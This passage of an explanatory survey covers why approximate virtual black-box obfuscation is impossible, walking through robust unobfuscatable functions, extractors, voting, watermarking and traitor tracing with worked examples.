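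Such a family provably exists if one-way functions exist. This is the same assumption as in the exact proof, because the pseudorandom functions used there also suffice to build f. If ε is negligible, so is ε · p(k), and the extractor almost always succeeds. A simulator with oracle access still can't distinguish γ from random noise, so no obfuscator of this kind can satisfy the virtual black-box property.

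The theorem doesn't rule out obfuscators with a fixed error of, say, 1% per input. Packaging many independent obfuscations of a program together and taking a majority vote would make the error negligible, so the theorem shows that the package is insecure. Each obfuscation might still be secure by itself, because VBB security doesn't cover an attacker who holds several obfuscations of the same program. Ruling out a 1% error per input requires a proof that also covers average-case approximation.

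### What fails when the errors stay in one place

Barak and colleagues left average-case approximation as an open question. Their proof doesn't answer it, because it relies throughout on each input giving the right output most of the time. An average-case obfuscator can make the same inputs fail in every program it produces.

An obfuscator could make D answer wrongly whenever the query is a NAND of two encrypted 1s. This affects about one in 64 random gate queries, so D is still right on more than 98% of them. Fresh encryptions of the same bits don't help, because the query is still a NAND of two encrypted 1s. An attacker might get around this error by computing NAND with other gates.

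An extractor cannot work around an error at α. Suppose the obfuscator makes the third part of the program output zeros on α, as that part already does on every other input. The new program differs from the original on a single input, so it is an almost perfect average-case approximation. But it no longer contains γ, a random string that appeared nowhere else in the original. Even with unlimited computing time, an extractor could recover γ only by guessing it among 2ᵏ possibilities.

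This family is therefore no longer unobfuscatable in the required sense. *On Non-Black-Box Simulation and the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2015) settled the open question with a different family, for which average-case obfuscation is also impossible.

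## Is obfuscation possible if the program need only be right on most inputs?

Black-box obfuscation remains impossible even if the obfuscated program has to be right on only 51% of inputs. Bitansky and Paneth proved this by constructing functions whose secret is not tied to any particular input. An attacker can extract the secret from the code if the program is right on slightly more than half of all inputs, no matter which ones it gets wrong.

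### Robust unobfuscatable functions

Take a family of functions f_K, one for each secret key K. The family is *robust unobfuscatable* if

1. no efficient algorithm with oracle access to f_K, for a random K, can find K with more than negligible probability, and
2. an efficient extractor can recover K from any circuit that agrees with f_K on at least a fraction ½ + ε of inputs, for any noticeable ε.

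A margin is *noticeable* if it is at least one over some polynomial in the security parameter k. A fixed margin of 1% is noticeable, while a margin of 1/2ᵏ is not. The extractor may need more time as ε shrinks.

The second condition concerns a single circuit and does not mention an obfuscator. With per-input approximation, the extractor could rely on the obfuscator's coin tosses to spread the errors across inputs. Here, someone who knows K and has studied the extractor may choose every error.

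Bitansky and Paneth proved two theorems about such functions:

- If trapdoor permutations exist, there is a robust unobfuscatable family, with agreement measured on uniformly random inputs. (A trapdoor permutation is a one-way function that rearranges its domain and is easy to invert with a secret key.)
- If one-way functions exist, there is a family whose secret can be extracted from any program that never gives a wrong answer, even if it refuses to answer with probability close to 1.

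The theorem about wrong answers stops at one half because below that level it can be ambiguous which function a program approximates.

### Computing a function where the program is wrong

Both theorems rely on *random self-reducibility*, the property that a function's value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs. Parity functions are the simplest example. Let s be a secret string of n bits, and let f(x) be 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where s has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For any two strings x and r,

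f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r),

where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The equation holds because the contributions of r cancel.

Suppose that a program P computes a linear function f correctly on 90% of inputs but is always wrong on a particular input x. We can still usually find f(x) by choosing a uniformly random string r and computing P(x ⊕ r) ⊕ P(r). Since x ⊕ r is also uniformly random, P is wrong on each of the two inputs with probability 10%. Both answers are therefore right at least 80% of the time, and when they are, the result is f(x).

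For example, take s = 101, so that f(x) adds the first and third bits of x. Let P be right everywhere except on 111, where it outputs 1 instead of 0.

| r | 111 ⊕ r | P(r) | P(111 ⊕ r) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| 001 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The other four values of r give the same pairs in reverse order. So six of the eight choices of r give the correct value at 111, although P itself never does.

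Taking the majority answer from several independent attempts makes an error less likely. If each attempt is right with probability 80%, the majority of 25 attempts is wrong about once in 2,700 times. With 101 attempts, it is wrong less than once in ten million times.

The method works if P is right on more than 75% of inputs, because the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is then below one half. No method could have a lower threshold for parities. Any two different parities agree on half of all inputs, so a program can match each of them on 75% of inputs, which leaves it ambiguous between the two.

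Parity functions can't be used to prove impossibility, because anyone with oracle access can learn the secret string s. Querying the string with a single 1 in position i returns the i-th bit of s, so n queries are enough. The proof needs a function that is self-reducible for someone who has code but still looks random to someone who can only query it.

### Hiding the secret in a difference

Yang and colleagues describe Bitansky and Paneth's function as a random-self-reducible version of Barak and colleagues' function. In the original function, C most needs changing, because an obfuscator can destroy its secret by changing its output on the single input α.

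We can replace C with two functions,

F(x) and G(x) = F(x ⊕ α) ⊕ β,

where F is a pseudorandom function. Yang and colleagues use this pair in a pseudorandom version of the construction. For every x,

F(x) ⊕ G(x ⊕ α) = F(x) ⊕ F(x) ⊕ β = β.

Anyone who knows α can therefore compute β from any x. The string α is now the difference between two inputs rather than a special input itself, and if x is uniformly random, so is each of those inputs.

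Let α = 10 and β = 01 again, and suppose that F maps 00 to 11, 01 to 00, 10 to 01, and 11 to 11.

| x | F(x) | x ⊕ α | G(x ⊕ α) | F(x) ⊕ G(x ⊕ α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 01 |
| 01 | 00 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 00 | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 01 |

Every row gives β. A wrong value of F or G affects only the row that contains it, so to hide β completely, an obfuscator would have to get at least one value wrong in every row, and so be wrong on at least half of the inputs to F and G.

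Someone with oracle access doesn't know α, so they can find a matching pair only by chance. With q queries split equally between F and G, they get q²/4 pairs, each of which has difference α with probability 1/2ᵏ. For k = 128 and a billion queries, the chance of a match is below one in 10²⁰, and without a match every reply looks random.

The extractor doesn't know α, but the function gives out encryptions of α, as D did in the exact proof. The extractor chooses a random x and builds a circuit that maps a string a to F(x) ⊕ G(x ⊕ a), using the obfuscated code for F and G. It evaluates this circuit on the encrypted α and gets an encryption of β. This step requires code for G, because the input to G is available only in encrypted form.

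### Disguising the gate queries

Homomorphic encryption would let the extractor evaluate that circuit on its own. To avoid assuming it exists, Bitansky and Paneth followed Barak and colleagues in having the function evaluate gates on encrypted bits. But this brings back the problem that a program obfuscated to be right only on most inputs can be wrong on every NAND of two encrypted 1s, and fresh encryptions of the same two bits don't help.

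One way around this is to disguise the bits as well. In the encryption scheme from the exact proof, a ciphertext is a random string followed by the encrypted bit, possibly flipped. Flipping the last bit of the ciphertext flips the encrypted bit without needing the key. The extractor can therefore flip each encrypted bit independently with probability 1/2.

Suppose that the true bits are a and b, the coin tosses are m and n, and the disguised bits are u = a ⊕ m and v = b ⊕ n. Whatever a and b were, u and v are uniformly random. The extractor submits their encryptions and gets back an encryption of uv, the AND of the two. It can then use the identity

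ab = (u ⊕ m)(v ⊕ n) = uv ⊕ mv ⊕ nu ⊕ mn.

The extractor knows m and n, so it can compute mn, and it already has ciphertexts for u and v. It still needs to add encrypted bits, which it can do with the same disguise. It turns an encryption of u ⊕ v into an encryption of a ⊕ b by flipping the encrypted bit when m ⊕ n = 1.

AND, ⊕ and bit flipping are enough to build any circuit. If every reply includes encryptions of both uv and u ⊕ v, the query doesn't reveal which operation the extractor needs. The program receives two encrypted random bits every time, so it can't single out the NAND of two 1s.

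The extractor must also disguise its query in the last step. In the exact proof, it submitted an encryption of β, but a program could fail on every ciphertext that decrypts to β. The extractor can instead submit an encryption of β ⊕ t for a random string t. The function then masks its reply with the value of F at an input that depends on t. Since the extractor chose t, it can query for that value and remove the mask.

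Each query on its own now looks like a random input, so the program's overall agreement with the original limits how often it can fail on any one query. This is why the theorem measures agreement on uniformly random inputs.

### Programs that refuse almost everything

Refusals are easier to handle than wrong answers because the extractor can detect them and try again, but retrying isn't always enough. Suppose that α begins with a 1 and that each query contains one input for F and one for G. A malicious program could refuse every query unless both inputs begin with 0. It would answer a quarter of all queries without error. But x and x ⊕ α always differ in their first bit, so the extractor could never get both F(x) and G(x ⊕ α).

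A standard remedy is to make the function take its inputs in large bundles. For example, a bundle might contain 1,000 inputs for F and 1,000 for G, and the program must either answer the whole bundle or reject it. Someone with oracle access gains nothing from this, because they could already submit the inputs one by one.

Bundles limit how many inputs the program can avoid. Suppose it refuses every bundle in which F receives an input from some blacklist. If the blacklist covers 1% of inputs, the probability that a random bundle gives F no blacklisted input is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A program that answers 1% of all bundles can blacklist at most 0.46% of the inputs to F, because 0.9954¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 1%. The same limit applies to G.

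To learn F(x), the extractor puts x at a random place in a bundle, fills the other places with random inputs, and repeats this with new bundles until the program answers. For at least 99% of choices of x, neither x nor x ⊕ α is on a blacklist. The program might also answer some inputs only extremely rarely. A longer calculation gives a somewhat weaker bound for these inputs, and using longer bundles compensates for this. The program's answers are never wrong, so the first one is correct.

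The extractor has to run G on an encrypted input, so it can't see a refusal and try again. Instead, it can evaluate one large circuit that contains many copies of the program with different bundles and outputs the first real answer. If each copy succeeds with probability 0.5%, 2,000 copies all fail only about once in 20,000 times.

### Checking the answers

Retrying is risky if the program gives wrong answers, because the extractor might accept one. Voting helps only if errors are fairly rare. Computing β takes two correct answers, so a program that is wrong on 40% of inputs could spoil up to 80% of attempts. To handle a program that is right on only half of inputs, the extractor has to detect wrong answers.

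Digitally signing each answer would not protect against a malicious obfuscator. The original program would have to contain the signing key, and the obfuscator receives that program, so it could build a new program that signs wrong answers.

According to Yang and colleagues, Bitansky and Paneth's extractor uses a verification key, which the function includes in every output. Such a key can be made from two standard tools, a *commitment* and a *non-interactive zero-knowledge proof*. The commitment hides the function's secrets and prevents anyone from later claiming that it contained different ones. The proof is a string that lets anyone check that a statement is true but reveals nothing else.

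The verification key contains the commitment and a random string that the proofs require. Each output consists of the answer, the verification key, and a proof that the committed secrets give this answer on this input. With a suitable proof system, no valid proof of a false statement exists, except with negligible probability over the choice of the random string. Even an obfuscator that has every secret therefore can't attach a valid proof to a wrong answer.

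An extractor that has the verification key can wrap an erring program in a circuit that checks each proof and outputs a refusal if the check fails. The wrapped program may refuse but never gives a wrong answer, so the extractor can proceed as before. Checking requires no secrets, so the extractor can also do it inside the encrypted computation, where it can't see the answers.

The extractor still has to find the right verification key. A malicious program can output a fake key on some inputs, with valid proofs about a different function. But a program that agrees with the original on 51% of inputs must output the true key on at least 51% of them, so the extractor can run the program on random inputs and take the key that appears most often. With 100,000 random inputs, the chance that the true key fails to get a majority is below one in 100 million.

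This step is why the limit is one half. After this step, the extractor could work with far more than 49% refusals. The verification key also makes the limit as low as possible, because two functions with different keys never give the same output on any input.

If the obfuscated program agrees with the original on less than half of inputs, the extractor could no longer tell which verification key is the true one, but it could list the candidates. For example, if the programs agree on 30% of inputs, at most three keys can each appear on 30% or more of the obfuscated program's outputs. Extracting a secret for each key should give a list of at most three secrets that includes the real one. Somebody with only oracle access to the original could not produce such a list, so lowering the agreement below one half would not by itself make the obfuscation secure.

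Canetti and colleagues remark in passing that the impossibility holds for any constant error bounded away from 1, which fits this argument, although their formal statement covers errors only up to one half. The amount of error tolerated matters in practice for traitor tracing, which tries to identify who leaked a decryption key by examining a pirated decoder that may work only a small fraction of the time. Robust unobfuscatable functions tolerate much more error than the functions of Barak and colleagues, but Zhandry writes in *White Box Traitor Tracing* that current techniques do not extend to decoders whose success rate is only one over a polynomial. A short list of suspects would be a poor substitute for identifying the leaker, since a malicious decoder could put innocent people on it.

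### From a single program to an obfuscator

Under the theorem, a circuit reveals its secret if its agreement with the original program exceeds one half. An average-case obfuscator guarantees such agreement only on average over its coin tosses.

Canetti and colleagues' averaging step closes this gap. If the average agreement is ½ + ε, more than a fraction ε of the obfuscated programs must agree with the original on at least ½ + ε/2 of inputs. For example, if the average agreement is 52%, more than 2% of the obfuscated programs agree with the original on at least 51% of inputs. The extractor recovers the entire key from each of these programs.

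The virtual black-box definition only allows the attacker to output one bit, so the attacker must still turn a recovered secret into a single bit that a simulator can't match. To do this, the attacker chooses a random set of positions in advance, runs the extractor, and outputs the parity of the recovered secret's bits in those positions.

If the recovered secret is correct, so is its parity. If it is wrong, perhaps because the obfuscator planted a decoy, its parity still matches the true one for half of all possible sets. In the example with 52% agreement, the attacker therefore outputs the true parity with a probability of about 51%, averaged over the possible sets, so the probability is at least that high for some set. A simulator with oracle access has no information about the secret, so for every nonempty set its probability of being right is negligibly close to 50%. The gap of about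 one percentage point violates the definition, which requires the difference to be negligible.

This also rules out obfuscators that err on each input with a fixed probability, such as 1%, since their average agreement with the original program is at least 99%. The same argument applies to any error probability on each input that is noticeably below one half.

### Which assumptions the theorems need

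The theorem about wrong answers relies on trapdoor permutations because the answers have proofs attached. In 1990, Uriel Feige, Dror Lapidot and Adi Shamir showed how to use trapdoor permutations to build non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs for all statements of the kind needed here. A program that never gives a wrong answer doesn't need such proofs, which is consistent with the weaker assumption in the theorem about refusals.

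RSA is the classic candidate for a trapdoor permutation, but it would no longer be one if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers. Assuming that trapdoor permutations exist is stronger than assuming that one-way functions do, since every trapdoor permutation is one-way but nobody knows how to build one from an arbitrary one-way function. One-way functions could therefore exist even if trapdoor permutations, which the theorem about wrong answers assumes, did not.

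Yang and colleagues later obtained robust extraction without trapdoor permutations, though for programs with fewer errors. The table compares their results with those of Bitansky and Paneth.

| What the program may do | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse almost always, but never err | One-way functions | Bitansky and Paneth |
| Err on a negligible fraction of inputs | One-way functions | Yang and colleagues |
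| Err on slightly under 1/6 of inputs | A particular homomorphic encryption scheme can safely encrypt its own key | Yang and colleagues |
| Err on slightly under 1/2 of inputs | Trapdoor permutations | Bitansky and Paneth |

The impossibility result for programs that err on a negligible fraction of inputs needs only the assumption that Barak and colleagues made for per-input approximation, but it also covers programs that are always wrong on the same inputs.

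Their functions must also meet the stricter requirement that all the outputs together look random. A verification key that appears in every output makes this impossible, so they could not include one. The lower tolerance for errors therefore doesn't show that trapdoor permutations are needed to reach one half.

Lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, are another possible basis for the theorem. One of Yang and colleagues' watermarking schemes uses non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs and relies only on standard lattice assumptions. Such proofs could probably replace the ones from trapdoor permutations in the argument above. The theorem would then hold even if factoring turned out to be easy, but it would still need a specific assumption about lattices rather than just the existence of one-way functions.

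Obfuscation itself might supply trapdoor permutations. Diffie and Hellman hoped to build one by obfuscating a pseudorandom permutation, and *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (2025) describes their proposal as still open.

The paper notes that earlier work had built trapdoor permutations from *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO) by a different method. iO is a weaker goal that only requires that nobody can tell apart the obfuscations of two equally large programs that compute the same function. But those permutations rearrange only some of the strings of a given length. In 2025 it was still unknown whether iO can give trapdoor permutations on all n-bit strings. Even if it can, that would not reduce the assumption to one-way functions, because iO is a much stronger tool.

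## How is a secret recovered from a program that is often wrong?

Yang and colleagues constructed a pseudorandom function with a secret that an extractor can recover from any program that computes the function correctly on slightly more than five-sixths of inputs. Unlike Bitansky and Paneth's extractor, this one can't check individual answers, so it relies on random-looking queries and voting.

They call such a function a *robust unobfuscatable PRF*. Whoever generates the key chooses the secret s, which could be a serial number or another key. Someone with only oracle access cannot efficiently distinguish the function from a random one, even if they chose s.

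### A function with four branches

The function's key contains s, two random strings α and β, the key of an ordinary pseudorandom function F, and the keys of a homomorphic encryption scheme. An input consists of a branch number, a string x, and a string c in ciphertext format. In the table, Dec(c) is the decryption of c, and x‖c means x followed by c.

| Branch | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| α branch | An encryption of α | Gives the extractor a starting point |
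| Plain branch | F(x‖c) | Supplies values of F for removing masks |
| β branch | F(x ⊕ α‖c) ⊕ β | Gives β to anyone who can shift x by α |
| s branch | F(x ⊕ Dec(c) ⊕ β‖c) ⊕ s | Gives s to anyone with a suitable encryption of β |

The plain and β branches work like the earlier pair F and G. Adding their outputs for two values of x that differ by α gives β. The s branch hides s in the same way, except that the two values must differ by Dec(c) ⊕ β. Anyone can compute this difference if c encrypts β plus a string they know.

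F takes c as part of its input because the outputs would otherwise not look random. Anyone can rerandomize the encryption of α from the α branch to get a different ciphertext of the same string. If F ignored c, the s branch would return the same output for both ciphertexts, which a random function would almost never do.

### The extraction, step by step

Suppose for now that the extractor has a circuit C that answers all of its queries correctly. It proceeds as follows:

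1. It runs C on the α branch with random x and c, and gets an encryption of α.
2. It picks random strings x₂ and c₂ and runs C on the plain branch, which gives y = F(x₂‖c₂).
3. It builds a new circuit P out of C. On input a, P runs C on the β branch with x₂ ⊕ a and c₂, and adds y to the result. The extractor evaluates P homomorphically on the encrypted α. Since P(α) = F(x₂‖c₂) ⊕ β ⊕ y = β, it gets an encryption of β.
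4. It picks a random string γ, turns the encryption of β into an encryption of β ⊕ γ, and rerandomizes it. Call the resulting ciphertext c₃.
5. It picks a random x₃ and runs C on the s branch with x₃ and c₃. Because Dec(c₃) ⊕ β = γ, the output is F(x₃ ⊕ γ‖c₃) ⊕ s.
6. It runs C on the plain branch with x₃ ⊕ γ and c₃, which gives F(x₃ ⊕ γ‖c₃). Adding this to the previous output leaves s.

Here is the same extraction with two-bit strings. Let α = 10, β = 01 and s = 11, and suppose F(11‖c₂) = 10 and F(11‖c₃) = 01.

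| Step | Extractor's choices | What it sees | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. α branch | Random x and c | A ciphertext | α = 10 |
| 2. Plain branch | x₂ = 11 | 10 | |
| 3. P on the encrypted α | | A ciphertext | β = 01 |
| 4. Add γ and rerandomize | γ = 11 | The ciphertext c₃ | β ⊕ γ = 10 |
| 5. s branch | x₃ = 00 | 10 | |
| 6. Plain branch | x₃ ⊕ γ = 11 | 01 | |

The last two outputs add up to 10 ⊕ 01 = 11, which is s.

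In step 3, C receives an encryption of 11 ⊕ 10 = 01. The β branch adds α, which gives 11 again, and returns F(11‖c₂) ⊕ β = 10 ⊕ 01 = 11. P then adds y = 10 and gets 01, which is β.

The extractor never has access to unencrypted α or β. It evaluates C gate by gate on encrypted bits, so it doesn't need to analyze how C works.

Someone with oracle access can complete the first two steps but gets stuck at the third, which requires the gates of C.

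### Why the obfuscator can't target the extractor's queries

As in Bitansky and Paneth's construction, the obfuscator can't single out the extractor's queries, because each one is practically a uniformly random string apart from its branch number. In step 3, for example, C receives x₂ ⊕ α, which is random because x₂ is. The queries in steps 2 and 3 are related, but a circuit can't detect this because it computes each answer from a single input.

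The ciphertext c₃ is harder to disguise. It has to look like a random string even to someone with the decryption key, because the obfuscator has that key and can build it into the program. Ordinary homomorphic encryption doesn't guarantee this.

Yang and colleagues start from a lattice-based scheme in which decryption produces a number modulo some large q. The number is close to 0 if the encrypted bit is 0 and close to q/2 if the bit is 1, with a little random noise in both cases. If q = 1,000,001 and the noise is at most 10, a genuine ciphertext decrypts to one of only 42 numbers, while a random string could decrypt to any of about a million. An obfuscated program could decrypt c and answer wrongly whenever the result is one of those 42. This would spoil every extraction but affect fewer than one in 20,000 random inputs.

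The extractor fixes this by adding a random number between 0 and 500,000 to the part of the ciphertext that carries the bit. An encrypted 0 can then fall anywhere in the lower half of the range and an encrypted 1 anywhere in the upper half, so decryption only has to check which half the result is in. Every bit of β ⊕ γ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the resulting number is spread almost evenly over the whole range. The noise blurs the edges slightly, but in the real scheme q is so much larger than the noise that the effect is negligible. Nobody can compute on a ciphertext after this change, but the extractor has already finished computing by then.

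The extractor also needs public material to compute on ciphertexts and rerandomize them. The function can't include a fixed public key in its outputs, because the repetition would make them recognizable. Each ciphertext therefore comes with its own randomized copy of what the extractor needs, including an encryption of the scheme's secret key and several encryptions of zero. Because the secret key is encrypted this way, the construction has to assume that the scheme can safely encrypt its own key.

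The extractor needs several encryptions of zero because a faulty program might bias a single one. For instance, the program could answer properly only when the encryption of zero doesn't begin with 000. The extractor would then rerandomize its ciphertexts with biased encryptions of zero. Adding up a random subset of several encryptions of zero removes the bias.

### How many errors the extractor can tolerate

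Suppose C is wrong on a fraction δ of all inputs. Each branch has a quarter of the inputs, so if the obfuscator puts all the errors into one branch, that branch is wrong on a fraction 4δ of its inputs. With δ = 0.05, this is 20%.

Getting an encryption of α takes one correct answer. Getting an encryption of β takes two, one from the plain branch and one from the β branch. Getting s from that encryption takes two more, one from the plain branch and one from the s branch. The error rates of any two branches add up to at most 4δ, not 8δ, because δ limits the total errors across all branches. If δ is 5%, for example, and the plain branch has an error rate of 20%, the β branch has no errors.

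The next table shows how often each stage succeeds when δ = 0.05.

| Where the errors are | Encryption of α | Encryption of β | Recovery of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every branch | 95% | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| 20% in the α branch | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% in the plain branch | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% in the β branch | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 20% in the s branch | 100% | 100% | 80% |

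Each percentage assumes that the previous stages succeeded. Errors hurt recovery most when they are all in the plain branch, because both later stages use that branch.

The extractor can make errors rarer by voting, but it can't vote on ciphertexts, because two encryptions of the same α look completely different and it can't tell a wrong one from a right one. Only s ever appears unencrypted, so the extractor has to do all its voting at the end.

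The extractor therefore makes N encryptions of α. It makes N encryptions of β from each of these, and computes N candidates for s from each encryption of β. It takes the majority of the candidates from each encryption of β, then the majority of these results for each encryption of α, and finally the majority of the N remaining results.

With δ = 0.05 and N = 101, this gives just over a million candidates. Each stage succeeds at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 such attempts is wrong less than once in a billion times. The extractor therefore recovers s almost every time from a program that is wrong on one input in twenty, no matter which inputs those are.

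Voting at each stage tolerates more errors than repeating the whole extraction and taking a single vote. With δ = 0.1, the obfuscator can make the plain branch wrong on 40% of its inputs. Two of the stages then each succeed 60% of the time, so a complete run succeeds only 36% of the time and a single majority vote could fail. Voting at each stage still works because 60% is a majority. With N = 1,001, each vote is again wrong less than once in a billion times, although the extractor now computes about a billion candidates.

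Voting in stages works as long as 4δ is below one half, so δ must be below 1/8. At 1/8, a program can be wrong on half of the plain branch, and the right answer is no longer guaranteed a majority.

### From one eighth to one sixth

Yang and colleagues raise the limit by removing the α branch. In the improved version, every output pairs a fresh encryption of α with the output of the plain, β or s branch.

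There are only three branches, each with a third of the inputs, so an obfuscator can raise the error rate in one of them to at most 3δ, which is below one half if δ is below 1/6. The extractor can get an encryption of α from any input, so these encryptions are now wrong on at most a fraction δ of inputs.

For δ = 0.05, the highest possible error rate in a branch falls from 20% to 15%. For δ = 0.15, it falls from 60% to 45%, which makes it possible to extract the secret by voting.

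The theorem covers programs that are wrong on up to 1/6 − ε of inputs, where ε is noticeable. The extractor uses N = k/ε² votes at each stage, where k is the security parameter. For an error rate of δ = 0.05 and k = 128, that is about 9,400 votes per stage and about 830 billion candidates. The example with 101 votes shows that fewer votes can be enough. The number of candidates grows only polynomially, so the extractor counts as efficient, although it is impractical with these settings.

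### Why queries reveal nothing

To someone with only oracle access, each output of F looks like a fresh random mask, unless two queries happen to give F the same input.

Two different queries to the same branch never do. They differ in c or in x, and for a fixed c each branch shifts every x by the same amount. A repeat must therefore involve two branches and the same c, and it requires one of the following:

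- For the plain and β branches, the two values of x must differ by α.
- For the plain and s branches, they must differ by Dec(c) ⊕ β.
- For the β and s branches, they must differ by α ⊕ β ⊕ Dec(c).

Before the first repeat, the replies from these branches look like independent random strings, so they give no information about α, β or the decryption key. The encryptions of α look random too, because the decryption key is still hidden. Each query can therefore cause the first repeat only by luck.

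Submitting the encryption of α as c doesn't help, because the shift in the s branch is then α ⊕ β, which is just as unknown as α. A useful c would have to encrypt the XOR of β and a known string, and the extractor can make such a ciphertext only because it has the code.

### Doing without homomorphic encryption

Yang and colleagues also constructed a version that needs only one-way functions. In this version, the function itself evaluates gates on encrypted bits, as in Barak and colleagues' proof.

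Three bits of the input select one of eight branches. Four branches work as before, one computes the NAND of two encrypted bits, one re-encrypts a single bit, and the other two output random-looking filler. Re-encryption is needed because a gate may use the same wire for both inputs. A query containing the same ciphertext twice would be easy to recognise, so the extractor replaces one copy with a fresh encryption of the same bit.

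This version tolerates errors only on a negligible fraction of inputs. A program can always be wrong on the NAND of two encrypted 1s while erring on only 1/32 of all inputs, because these queries make up a quarter of one branch. More generally, if a program is wrong on a fraction δ of all inputs, its error rate on these queries can be as high as 32δ. The extractor has to evaluate P gate by gate, and P contains the entire obfuscated program. With a million gates, δ would have to be below about one in three billion to keep the total risk of an error at these gates under 1%.

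The extractor can't correct errors by voting here because it can't identify which encrypted bits are wrong. It would have to keep several versions of each gate's output and continue the computation separately from each. With three versions per gate, a circuit of 1,000 gates would lead to 3¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Homomorphic encryption avoids this because the extractor evaluates all of P by itself in one stage, however many gates P has.

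This shows only that voting is too slow. Yang and colleagues don't prove that every extractor for a pseudorandom function based on one-way functions alone must have the same limitation.

### Decryption programs that reveal their owner

Zhandry obtained a robust unobfuscatable function for decryption by combining ordinary unobfuscatable functions with traitor tracing. In traitor tracing, each subscriber has a different key that decrypts the same broadcasts, which makes it possible to identify the source of a leaked decoder.

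Earlier schemes traced arbitrary decoders by querying them, without using their code. But if anyone can trace a decoder with queries, anyone can also identify an honest subscriber by sending them ciphertexts and watching how they react. Zhandry gives the example of an encrypted group chat for dissidents, where government agents could learn the members' identities by posting messages. The paper proves that no scheme with public, query-only tracing can prevent this.

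An unobfuscatable function seems ideal for protecting honest subscribers, but a leaked decoder may be far too unreliable for Barak and colleagues' extractor.

Zhandry's solution gives each subscriber's key a secret number τ and an unobfuscatable function g that contains the subscriber's identity. Each ciphertext contains a message, a number z and, if needed, an input x for g. The key then works as follows:

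- If z is less than τ, it decrypts the message.
- If z is greater than τ, it refuses.
- If z equals τ, it decrypts the message when g(x) = 1 and refuses when g(x) = 0 or there is no x.

Ordinary broadcasts have z = 0, so every subscriber can read them. The scheme uses *functional encryption*, in which the holder of a key can learn one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. A subscriber can therefore learn whether their key decrypts a ciphertext, but not the values of z and x.

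Suppose a leaked decoder correctly identifies which of two messages a broadcast contains 60% of the time. For z below τ, its success rate must stay at 60%, because its maker couldn't distinguish these ciphertexts from ordinary broadcasts. For z above τ, the rate drops to 50%, because the key no longer decrypts anything. An investigator can find τ by a binary search for this drop, then set z = τ and choose any x. A success rate of 60% means g(x) = 1, and a rate of 50% means g(x) = 0. With 5,000 test ciphertexts, the investigator would confuse the two less than once in a billion tries.

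A barely useful decoder thus becomes an almost perfectly reliable program for g. The investigator runs the extractor for unobfuscatable functions on this program and obtains the subscriber's identity.

The program for g may still fail on special inputs. For example, if x is the system's master key, the decoder could use it to recognise the test. Zhandry shows that this does no harm. If extraction fails, one can efficiently find an input on which the program for g is wrong, but the leaker has no efficient way to produce one.

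The guarantee depends on who made the decoder. Someone with the master key could write one that decrypts ordinary broadcasts but fails on every test, and tracing it would not identify a real subscriber. The functions of Bitansky and Paneth don't have this limitation, since their extractor works on any circuit that agrees with the function often enough. Zhandry's result still covers an efficient obfuscator that receives only a subscriber's key, because such an obfuscator is in the same position as a leaker.

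### Contrived functions with a practical use

Barak and colleagues had already constructed unobfuscatable pseudorandom functions and encryption schemes, but not robust ones. The newer results show that a function can meet a standard security definition and still reveal its secret through code with many errors. Diffie and Hellman's idea was to publish an obfuscated encryption program. Even if users would accept errors on 5% of inputs, knowing that the program uses a secure pseudorandom function wouldn't be enough to consider it safe to publish. One would also need a reason to believe that this particular function is safe to obfuscate.

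The functions are still specially built, and nobody would include something like the s branch by accident. The results give no reason to think that a widely used cipher such as AES has a similar weakness.

In *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications*, Branco, Döttling and colleagues propose ways to obfuscate other pseudorandom functions under a weaker, average-case definition of security. They also find classes of pseudorandom functions that serve as counterexamples, which *Evasive LWE* (2025) describes as contrived and "self-referential". *Evasive LWE* also presents an attack on a lattice assumption behind their work.

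Yang and colleagues built their function for software watermarking, where an unremovable secret is useful. Their watermarked program returns two values for each input, one from the function that carries the mark and one from a robust unobfuscatable PRF. An investigator uses the secret s to find the mark. A thief who keeps the program working on most inputs has to leave s extractable.

In the simplest version, the owner marks the program by changing its output at one secret input. The secret s contains this input and the result of applying a one-way function to the original output. An investigator extracts s, runs the suspect program on the input, applies the same function to the program's output, and checks that the result differs from the one in s. A thief can also extract s, but can't work out the original output from it and so can't undo the change.

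This gave the first watermarking schemes for pseudorandom functions in which anyone can mark a program or check for a mark. They don't need an authority to hold a secret key, which in earlier schemes also let the authority remove marks. With homomorphic encryption, the mark survives changes to almost one-sixth of the program's outputs. *Public Key Watermarkable PRFs with Dynamic Bounded Collusion* later used the same framework to protect against thieves who compare several marked copies.

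## What else follows from the impossibility of approximate obfuscation?

Canetti and colleagues used robust unobfuscatable functions to rule out error-free obfuscators that rely on a public source of randomness. Bitansky and Paneth used such functions to build proofs that stay reliable when an attacker can reset the device that checks them.

### Random oracles do not make obfuscation possible

A *random oracle* is a public function whose values are completely random. Everyone can query it, including the obfuscator, the obfuscated program and the attacker. Cryptographers use it as an idealized model of a hash function such as SHA-256.

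Some programs are easy to obfuscate with a random oracle R. One example is a program that outputs 1 on a secret input α and 0 on every other input. The obfuscator queries R on α and publishes a program that contains R(α). On input x, the published program outputs 1 if R(x) = R(α). An attacker who reads the code sees only a random string, so the only way to find α is to guess it.

Barak and colleagues showed that a random oracle doesn't make general obfuscation possible if the original programs can query it too. In 2004, Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai asked whether an obfuscator could use a random oracle to protect all ordinary programs, which don't query one.

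The proof for exact programs doesn't settle this question. Its extractor runs the obfuscated code on an encrypted α, one gate at a time. If the code queries an oracle, the extractor may need the oracle's value at a point it has only in encrypted form. It can't compute this value under encryption, because the oracle has no gates to evaluate.

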